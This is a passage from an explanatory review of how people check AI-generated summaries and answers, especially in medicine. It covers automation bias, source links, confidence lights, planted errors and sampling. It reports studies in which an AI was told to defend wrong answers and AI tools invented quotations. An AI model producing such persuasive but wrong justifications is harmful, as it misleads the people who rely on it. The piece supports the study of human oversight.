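| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the last two rows show a large difference in the errors caught. They follow from the first two because seven answers in ten were right. If *a* is the share of right answers accepted and *h* is the catch rate, then:

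acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − h)

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3h

Subtracting accuracy from acceptance and solving for h gives h = 0.5 − (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ 0.6. For the AI explanation, that is 0.5 − (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. These are approximations, since the share of wrong answers may have varied a little between the groups. The paper charts the catch rates and reports significantly worse detection with explanations than with passages or the full article. The gap was larger for passages, which matches the order of the derived rates.

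The explanations mainly made participants readier to accept whatever they were checking. Participants with explanations were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 1.8, compared with 1.9 for passages and 2.0 for the full article. Response bias differed far more, at 1.15 for explanations, 0.07 for passages and 0.35 for the full article. Both measures are rough because they come from group averages.

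The questionnaire results were similar. Participants trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the passages or the article. But those given explanations had more trust in the AI that had written the answers, rating their trust at 5.4 out of seven, compared with 4.1 for those given the article and 4.3 for those given passages. They were as confident in their own judgements as the other participants, so they did not realise they had missed more.

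The way the researchers produced the explanations probably exaggerated the harm. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The AI sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite this instruction, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 40% therefore describes people who were given a case for the answer and told it was an impartial check. An AI instructed to look for errors might have done much better.

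Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had mostly left the support unopened, and replaced people who did this repeatedly. This probably raised all three catch rates, because the results describe people who looked at the evidence, whereas many participants in the experiments with links never did.

### When a verdict helps more

Passages did better than verdicts when the AI was wrong in all three experiments that compared them, and verdicts did better when it was right. Which display produces more right judgements therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept behaving as they did in each experiment, the break-even point would be:

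loss when the AI is wrong ÷ (loss when it is wrong + gain when it is right)

| Experiment | AI right: passages → verdict | AI wrong: passages → verdict | AI accuracy at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 79% → 87% | 54% → 35% | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 79% → 86% | 64% → 45% | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% → 98% | 81% → 40% | 74% |

The three results are surprisingly close, given how different the tasks were. They also show how much the case for passages depends on the choice of material. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences in the Google DeepMind comparison and 70% of the answers in the CSIRO one, both below break-even. A good summariser should be right far more often than that, and a reviewer who only wanted to get the most judgements right would then do better with verdicts.

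But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a summariser writes 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and reviewers respond as the CSIRO participants did.

| | False statements missed | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages | about 10 | about 151 |
| AI explanation | about 30 | about 19 |

With passages, reviewers would catch 20 more errors but needlessly reject about 132 more true statements. Passages would be the better choice if missing an error was at least seven times as harmful as rejecting a true statement. Missing the apixaban error is easily that harmful, since the anaesthetist can look up a true statement that she doubts. But in a summary with 40 statements, she would doubt about six true ones, and looking them up could take most of her fifteen minutes.

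These figures don't account for the tendency to miss rare errors, which would probably increase the misses with either display. A verdict from a checker that was more accurate than the summariser and made different mistakes would also change the calculation, but none of the three experiments tested such a checker. In the first two, the verdict came from the same process that had gathered the evidence, and in the third, it came from an AI instructed to defend the answer.

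### Experts and long files

All the participants in these experiments were recruited online, and most knew little about what they were checking. Irons and colleagues expect professionals who care about the quality of their data to accept fewer explanations. Less encouragingly, the Google DeepMind raters who improved with practice gained nothing from quotations and still did worse with the AI's full output than without it. However, they could search the web themselves, and skilled raters may have found evidence as good as the AI's. Even a skilled anaesthetist with 340 unsorted pages has more to gain from a program that finds the right one.

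A longer file also makes the program more likely to find the wrong passage. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, although the search covered an encyclopaedia with clear, edited text. When some of the evidence was missing, participants who relied on the passages were much less accurate, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. The same gap in the evidence can therefore mislead both the AI and the person checking it.

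The search method can add to this. The CSIRO program looked for paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer, even if the answer was wrong. When the AI gave a false location, such as Alberta, no paragraph could confirm it, and most participants noticed. A patient's file is less consistent than a news article, so a search for "apixaban stopped in March" might well rank the nurse's mistaken note above the cardiologist's letter.

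A few passages, however well chosen, are not enough to check some statements. When the CSIRO participants checked a single fact, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. When they checked a list or a summary of findings, those with the full article were the most accurate. They did significantly better than the explanation group, but not significantly better than the passage group, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

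The articles were also short enough to read in a few minutes. Participants were most accurate when they had the full article, and they spent 45.8 seconds on each answer. The anaesthetist could not read 340 pages in that time, so she could not rely on the same kind of support. Yet she may need the full record to check a statement such as "No previous problems with anaesthesia", because a program could print three genuine passages beside it, each from the chart of an uneventful operation, and leave out the 2011 chart.

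## Source links in professionals' tools

Software for professionals usually leaves the source text in the file and gives the reviewer a link to it. Some links take her closer to the right line than others, which affects how long a check takes and how much of the surrounding text she sees.

### From the whole document to a single line

A link on the false apixaban sentence could work at any of four levels.

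| The link opens | What the anaesthetist sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A whole document | The cardiologist's March letter, from the top | Search the letter for apixaban |
| A section | The letter's list of medicines | Find apixaban in the list, and look elsewhere for the reason it changed |
| A sentence | The letter, scrolled to the highlighted line about apixaban | Compare the line with the summary, and read around it if it is unclear |
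| A passage beside the summary | Both texts at once, with the matching words highlighted as she points at a phrase | Compare the two |

Suppose finding a line in a long document takes two minutes and comparing it with the summary takes another twenty seconds. In fifteen minutes, she could check six statements with links to whole documents, or all forty with links to sentences. Searching does have one advantage, because she sees other text along the way and might notice that the next paragraph postpones the change of dose.

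A passage without its surroundings can be hard to interpret. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants checked AI answers against passages that software had selected. One passage named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force. Long passages were also hard to interpret. When participants had no passage, or an inadequate one, they often went back to keyword searches. Highlighting a line inside the full document is a reasonable compromise because the reader can see the text around it.

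Highlighting may save less time on incorrect answers than on correct ones. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions about 25% faster when the key facts were highlighted (47 seconds against 62). *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages. The extension cut the average checking time from 73 seconds to 67, but the time for incorrect answers hardly changed (76 and 77 seconds).

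### Linked summaries in hospitals

One study of chart review came close to the anaesthetist's situation. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, such as whether the patient had had a recent heart scan. The physicians alternated between using the hospital record alone and using it with an AI summary. Each summary ended with a list of the source notes' types and dates. The references were not clickable, so to check a statement, a physician had to find the note in the record and then the line in the note.

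| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had a larger effect. The average time fell from 12.50 minutes for a physician's first patient to 8.57 minutes for the last. Even so, all eight physicians said they were likely to use the summaries at work, and seven thought the summaries would save them time. They valued the references, but suggested showing each source when the reader hovers over its reference, so that readers wouldn't have to scroll to the bottom of the page.

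When physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Their overall accuracy was similar with and without a summary, but every summary had references, so the experiment could not show whether the references helped. The researchers also planted no errors, and similar overall accuracy can hide mistakes that a summary caused.

More precise links are popular with clinicians. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a display in which clicking any summary sentence opened the original note at the best-matching line. The 46 participants ranged from medical students to senior doctors. They gave the display an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and some said it saved them time.

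The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024 and used two invented patient charts. At least one author is affiliated with a software vendor. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checks took or whether clinicians found errors, and they acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the links help with either.

Clinicians in these sessions wanted to check only some statements, mainly clinically important or unexpected ones. An anaesthetist who worked this way would probably check the apixaban sentence, because it affects whether she can give a spinal injection. She would be less likely to check an ordinary-looking error, such as "multiple sclerosis" in place of mitral stenosis.

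For simplicity, the display also linked each summary sentence to only one source sentence, even when the summary sentence drew on several, so a click might show support for only part of the statement. The software counted a link as "verified" if the two sentences were similar enough in meaning, a test the false apixaban sentence might pass.

### Finding the document but not the passage

Readers may not find the supporting evidence even when a citation is correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five physicians try a tool that answers questions about traditional Chinese medicines for children with flu (*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*). The physicians asked their own questions, then looked for the cited publications and passages in a collection of PDFs. All five reported finding the publication, but one could not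 find the passage.

All five, including the physician who had not found the passage, gave the tool full marks for ease of locating evidence. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people find the right line. Li and colleagues did not check whether the other four had found the right passages.

The Home Office also relied on users' reports when it evaluated its policy-search tool, which finds and summarises official information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. In a pilot in late 2024, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 worked without it. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. They saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the asylum interview and 25 when writing the decision, according to times they logged themselves.

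Users could not rely on the tool's answer alone and had to open the full policy document. The references may have helped them find it, and users of the department's interview summaries had no such help. But the 82% covers information and references together, so it does not show how useful the references were. In the survey after the pilot, 79% of respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy documents accurately. Only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no benefit over searching the documents directly. The evaluation did not report how often users caught a wrong answer.

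### Which checks referees would give to AI

Referees of research papers have long had to check citations that human authors supply. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 referees and surveyed another 203. Those surveyed had published at one of two large 2026 conferences, one on human-computer interaction and the other on AI, so their views may not represent those of referees for journals in other fields. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care about citations more than most.

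Lack of time was the most common difficulty, reported by 87.7% of referees, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact statement in a cited source. In answers to an open question about tools, more referees wanted to be shown the evidence than to have an AI judge it: 35.5% asked for help finding the supporting passage, and 18.7% asked for help checking whether the claim represented the source faithfully.

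The survey offered referees five ways to divide citation checking with AI, from doing it all themselves to leaving it all to AI. Fewer than 10% chose the last option. Referees would give AI a larger role in checking citations for historical background than for a method, a theory or work that the author criticises. They also considered citations for methods and theories more important than background citations, and put more effort into checking them.

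The interviews and written comments suggest several reasons why people rejected full delegation, though Fang and colleagues did not ask about this directly. Some referees worried that the AI would invent things, and a few worried that researchers would lose the skill of checking. Others saw reading the sources as a chance to learn. One interviewee felt that delegating everything would be incompatible with the role, saying "I don't think I can take responsibility as a reviewer anymore."

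People who want to keep control of a check do not always carry it out. Referees generally rated citations as important, but few said they checked almost all citations to work they did not know. Their instructions may be part of the reason, since about half of the 188 who read reviewing guidelines had never seen them mention checking citations.

### Do links help people catch errors?

None of these studies compared how many errors professionals caught in the same faulty text with and without links. Two experiments presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, came a little closer by recording what professionals did with different kinds of links.

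In the first study, *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 journalists, film-makers and other creative professionals developed stories about climate change with an AI that quoted research documents. In the basic version, a numbered badge opened the whole document. The other version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how well it matched the source, and a click opened the document at the quoted words.

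With the coloured underlines, participants hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times, compared with 3.46 in the basic version. But they opened an average of only 2.58 documents, compared with 1.77, and that difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the extra hovering was over the underlined quotations, which did nothing in the basic version, so some of it may have been the mouse crossing the text.

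The colours seemed to direct attention, since participants hovered over each red quotation more often than over each green one. The researchers examined all 84 yellow and red quotations and found that 79 were wrong, mostly because the AI had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They did not report how many of these errors participants caught. A genuine quotation that failed to support the AI's point would still appear in green, without a warning.

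The second experiment, *PaperTrail*, studied researchers and engineers at NASA. Both versions it tested had links to source text, so it compared two kinds of link rather than links with no links. It measured reliance by how much of an AI draft's wording participants kept, which does not show the share of errors they caught.

Direct evidence on known errors comes only from people without professional expertise. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links on AI summaries of medical notes. Most of the 20 people in the analysis were patients. They saw the summary and the note side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Participants answered questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, half with links and half without.

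Participants gave the right answer 70% of the time with links (about 28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% of the time without them (about five of 40). They also answered faster with links, taking an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. They were no more confident with links than without.

The experiment's conditions favored links. Each question directed participants to the part of the summary that was wrong, so they did not have to decide what to check, and a typical note was only about 300 words long. Experts might also gain less from links than patients, because they would probably catch more errors without them.

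A full check takes experts much longer than following a few links. Before the study, physicians typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on each pair of texts, checking summaries and their links and proposing corrections. A typical summary had only 150 words.

Links that show only supporting text may not help at all. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online participants whether sentences from AI answers were fit to cite. For 20 of the 35 sentences, one part of the source material supported the sentence and another contradicted it, so participants should have declined to cite it as it stood.

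| What participants saw | Conflicts caught |
|---|---|
| Full source, no highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences highlighted in green | 23.4% |
| Supporting sentences in green, contradicting ones in red | 51.9% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but Chu and colleagues suggest that green highlights may make readers think they have seen all the relevant evidence. This could easily happen with the hip patient's file. If the software highlighted the nurse's mistaken note in green but not the cardiologist's letter, the note would seem to confirm to the anaesthetist that the patient had stopped apixaban.

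This may also explain why the patients in *Traceable Text* did much better with links. When a summary contradicted the note, their links could lead to the passage that showed the error. Chu's participants, however, missed almost half the contradictions even when these were highlighted in red. Human annotators had chosen those highlights, and software would sometimes choose wrongly. The researchers' own program identified 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in its test.

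### Facts that have no link

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from ten physicians who tried AI summaries in a hospital's record system. Their comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. These counts cover only the problems that physicians noticed, so they do not give the true rate of either. One physician pointed out that a summary had left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the source notes.

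Some displays also work in the other direction, from the source to the summary. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' display, holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that the summary covers, so the reader can see what the summary omits. *PaperTrail* shows claims from the source papers that are missing from the AI's answer. Either approach is practical for a short note or a few papers, but not for a 340-page file.

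The heart-failure study suggests that physicians do look beyond a summary when they have a specific question about something it may not mention. They answered 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures from the summary alone, but only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart medicine. For the rest, they consulted the record. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something a summary states than to trust that something it omits is also absent from the record. But these physicians knew what to look for because they were working from a questionnaire, whereas the anaesthetist would have to think of asking about difficult airways herself.

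## Workflows that keep the reviewer judging

A hospital could add steps to the review rather than rely on the anaesthetist to think of asking about difficult airways. It could have her list her questions before the summary appears, require her to open certain sources, or occasionally test her with a planted error. These steps address different causes of missed errors, and each takes some of her fifteen minutes.

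### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are less likely to anchor on an AI's answer if they have already committed to their own. Making them answer first is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but on one question in four it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In one version, participants answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

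| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | AI wrong | AI right (derived) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| AI with explanation | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| AI with explanation and forced thinking | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants also rejected a few more of the AI's right suggestions (middle column, calculated from the other two). The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

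The more participants trusted and liked the version they used, the worse they did on the AI's errors. A hospital that chose a design by satisfaction survey might therefore pick the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forced thinking improved people's ability to find the ingredient to remove about equally, whether or not they enjoyed mental effort. Those who did enjoy it gained more only on a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement.

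Steps that force reviewers to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which such steps made automation bias worse.

### Reading order in radiology

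Many AI products for medical imaging already follow the answer-first pattern, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. The radiologist reads the image alone, then reads it again with the AI's results.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI results affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings with the clearest right answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right.

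These differences are small, and they are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags. The researchers were surprised that judging first took no longer (a median of 139 seconds per image, against 152).

The radiologists who had judged first avoided the AI's errors partly by ignoring it, which was a drawback because the AI was right more often than they were, on 94% of findings against 90%. After seeing its results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it.

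Radiologists in another experiment were much more willing to change their minds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they switched from a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The two rates are not directly comparable, because radiologists might have chosen the wrong category in some of the first 65 cases without any AI. Still, judging first did not stop them from adopting wrong ratings, perhaps because an error of one category is easy to accept even after making a decision.

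The order can also influence the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, although doctors did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The researchers planted no errors, so these scores do not show which order helps doctors catch errors.

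When doctors went first, they pasted their own diagnoses into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The summariser should therefore not see the anaesthetist's first impressions before it writes, because its agreement with her would then mean very little.

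Judging first is harder with a file than with an X-ray, because the reviewer can't form a view of the patient until she has read something. She could spend three minutes on the admission form and the latest clinic letter, then write down a provisional plan and a list of questions. She could then compare the summary with her notes, though a first view based on only two documents may be as misleading as the summary.

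### Warnings and confidence signals

Warning the reviewer takes less time than having her answer first, and it targets complacency by raising her estimate of how likely an error is. But she can't tell from a warning that never changes which statement to check. In Skitka's experiment, a constant reminder to verify did not reduce errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues had already found that wrong advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians by 14 points. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, they tested a warning that varied from case to case. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases to diagnose, and the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

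A control group, chosen at random, saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians also saw two cues. One was a line at the top of the panel that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a percentage and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. The trial's registration explains how the light worked. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

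- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%, although a general safety warning stayed on the screen.

Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

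That is an encouraging result from real physicians, and the cues took them almost no extra time. The 7.6 points is an average over all six cases. If the cues helped only where the advice was wrong, the gain on those three cases would be about 15 points, roughly half of the 28 points that physicians seem to have lost with each flawed recommendation in the earlier trial. Part of the gain could instead have come from physicians accepting more of the good advice. Physicians also saw the two cues together, so the effect of the accuracy figure can't be separated from that of the light.

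The traffic light probably did better in this test than it would in practice, because people had deliberately put the errors into the text. A model is likely to detect such errors more easily than those that models tend to make themselves. If all three models misread the March letter as the summariser did, the false apixaban sentence would get a green light. A traffic light is a kind of verdict, and wrong verdicts made participants in other experiments miss more errors. The light also can't mark a fact that the summary leaves out, so the 2011 chart would have no light.

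### Planted errors with feedback

Reviewers rarely learn what they have missed. Airports address a similar problem in baggage screening with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message explaining either that the weapon she reported was a test or that she missed it. With this method, screeners see targets more often and get feedback they almost never get from real bags.

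Laboratory research supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their 2007 paper, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, reports that several attempts to correct this effect failed, but short bursts of practice in which targets were common and participants received feedback on their accuracy worked. Participants then remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

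The closest evidence on AI output comes from the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their results. The study had no comparison group that went without results, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

In a hospital, the software might change one dose in every tenth summary, then reveal the change and restore the right dose just before the anaesthetist signed. The hospital could also measure how often reviewers catch these planted errors during ordinary work. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. An anaesthetist who reviewed 20 summaries a week would see two planted errors a week and need almost a year to reach 100, whereas a department of ten would need five weeks. The method is therefore more practical for assessing a department than for assessing one doctor.

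Someone might act on a planted error before learning that it is false. A baggage screener's test weapon exists only on her screen, but an anaesthetist might telephone a surgeon about a false dose before she signs the summary. The software would have to keep the altered summary out of the permanent record, and the hospital would have to exclude emergencies from the tests. Reviewers might also start looking mainly for the kind of error that the software plants. If it only changed doses, they could become very good at checking doses and no better at noticing a missing chart.

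### Compulsory source checks

If the anaesthetist is required to open the sources for the most important statements, she no longer decides whether checking them is worth the effort, but she may still check them poorly.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Their accuracy was 70.8% without the model and 82.6% with it. The results depended heavily on how they rated the sources.

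| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

When a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer, physicians who had been right switched to that answer almost two-thirds of the time. The citation may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found the AI persuasive might have rated its sources generously. Even so, making physicians look at the sources and judge whether they supported the answer did not stop them from accepting wrong answers that looked well supported.

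The wording of the check might help. An anaesthetist who is asked "Does the March letter support this statement?" can see the word apixaban and click "yes". If she is asked "What dose of apixaban does the March letter give?", she has to look for the dose, and a patient who has stopped the drug has none. Asking about the fact itself rules out the kind of generic check that missed defects in the coding study. Such questions take longer to write, however, and the hospital would have to prepare them for each kind of statement.

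### Sampling the remaining statements

She can't check everything this way, so a hospital might require her to check a random sample. Suppose that a summary contains 40 statements, that 2% of statements are wrong, and that a check finds an error nine times in ten. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 per summary. If she checks 10% of the statements at random, the number left is:

0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.728, or about 0.73

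Four random checks therefore remove less than a tenth of the errors. Targeting the checks changes which errors remain. Suppose eight of the 40 statements could change her decision and are wrong as often as the others.

| What she checks | Errors left in the 8 decisive statements | Errors left in the other 32 | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 statements at random | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
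| 4 decisive statements | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| All 8 decisive statements | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| All 8, and 4 of the others at random | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Four targeted checks leave as many errors in total as four random ones, but fewer of the remaining errors could harm the patient. Checking all eight decisive statements removes 90% of the errors that could change her decision. The total falls faster if the targeted statements are also the most likely to be wrong. If the eight contained half of all the errors, checking them would leave 0.44 errors instead of 0.66.

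The hospital should choose in advance which categories to check, such as blood thinners, allergies, heart valves and previous anaesthetics. If the AI chose them based on its own confidence, the check would miss the errors it is confident about. A fixed list has gaps too. If the AI wrote "multiple sclerosis" instead of "mitral stenosis", the error might appear under neurology, which isn't on the list.

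The random sample, by contrast, shows how often the summariser is wrong. Checking four random statements per summary finds an error in only about 7% of summaries, although about 55% contain at least one. An anaesthetist who judged the software by her own samples would see about thirteen clean results for every bad one and could easily grow complacent. If the hospital pooled the samples from 250 summaries, it would have 1,000 checked statements and could expect about 18 errors, which is enough to notice if an update doubled the error rate.

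All these figures assume that a check finds 90% of errors. If checks found only 43%, as in the coding study, checking the eight decisive statements would leave 0.09 decisive errors instead of 0.02.

### Searching the file for omissions

Finding a fact that the summary omits takes a separate search. Evidence from mammography suggests that people can look less carefully when an AI flags nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, in 14 of which the AI missed a cancer. With these misses, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time.

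An omission from an AI summary could be even harder to notice than a finding the AI fails to mark on a mammogram, because the reviewer still has the whole mammogram in view but sees only the summary of a file.

The anaesthetist could protect herself by writing down her questions before she reads the summary, then answering them from the file. To find out whether anyone has had trouble placing a breathing tube in this man, for example, she would check his old anaesthetic charts. The doctors in the heart-failure study went back to the record when they had questions like this, so writing the questions down probably helps more than any general instruction to be thorough.

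This check takes the most time. A keyword search would probably not find handwriting on a scanned chart, so she might have to look through every chart from an earlier operation. That might take two minutes if the hospital sorted the file by document type, but in an unsorted file of 340 pages she might not finish. She could have a second AI search the file for her questions, but if it could not read the 2011 chart either, its answer would falsely reassure her.

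### Accountability and workload

Making reviewers accountable for the result should give them more reason to check. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation bias causes.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment with 96 Chinese physicians. They diagnosed ten written cases and, after seeing GPT-5.2's advice, could revise their answer if the two differed. Before they began, three of the four groups read a statement about who would be responsible for the result.

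| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| The physician alone | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Shared responsibility may have reduced accuracy, although the drop could be due to chance. Physicians in the shared-responsibility group also had a much wider gap between confidence and accuracy, 38 points compared with 15 in the group with no statement.

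The prompts shown when physicians disagreed with the AI worked best, but they may not have helped physicians resist errors. Physicians who saw them agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than those who saw no statement. The cases came from the Chinese medical licensing examination, on which a strong model should usually be right, so the gain may have come from accepting good advice. The physicians also faced no real patients or lawsuits. For the anaesthetist, such a prompt would work only if she had formed her own view first, because otherwise there would be no disagreement to trigger it.

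Holding her responsible is also unfair if she has no time to do the work. The twelve source checks in the last row of the sampling table take six minutes at half a minute each, and three questions for the file take another six at two minutes each. If she needs two minutes to read the summary, she has one minute left for the decision. If a hospital used the summaries to cut her time to ten minutes, either the hospital or the reviewer would have to drop some of the checks.

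Training helped Skitka's students to resist wrong instructions but not to notice omissions, and there is little evidence that the benefits of training last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them between tasks, and having them keep up the skills that automation would otherwise replace. Their proposals concern AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, but an anaesthetist who uses AI summaries could follow the advice on skills by preparing one case a week from the full file.

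### Second reviewers

A second reviewer might catch errors the first one missed. If each independently caught 40% of errors, together they would catch 64%, because both would miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The second would add much less if both read the same summary first and found the same errors plausible. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if she starts with the file instead of the summary.

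Breast screening offers some evidence, because two readers often judge each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases where an AI gave the first opinion with cases where a radiologist did. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one, so they were evidently willing to overrule the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because at its chosen setting it raised more false alarms for them to correct.

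Resolving disagreements also takes time. The same paper describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Cancer detection did not fall and the number of human readings halved, but the number of cases that needed a further decision because the readers disagreed rose by 38%. In a hospital with one anaesthetist available, a second review might delay the operation, so a second review makes most sense for the few statements that could cause serious harm.

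### Whether human review is a safeguard

Lawmakers often treat a human reviewer as protection against a faulty AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

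The Act, passed in 2024, gave most high-risk systems until August 2026 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for uses such as asylum decisions, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular system therefore depends on the amended timetable. Some summarisers may be exempt altogether, because the Act excludes certain systems that only do preparatory work for a decision and pose no significant risk. The evidence on anchoring and omissions weakens the case for that exemption, since a preparatory summary can shape the whole decision.

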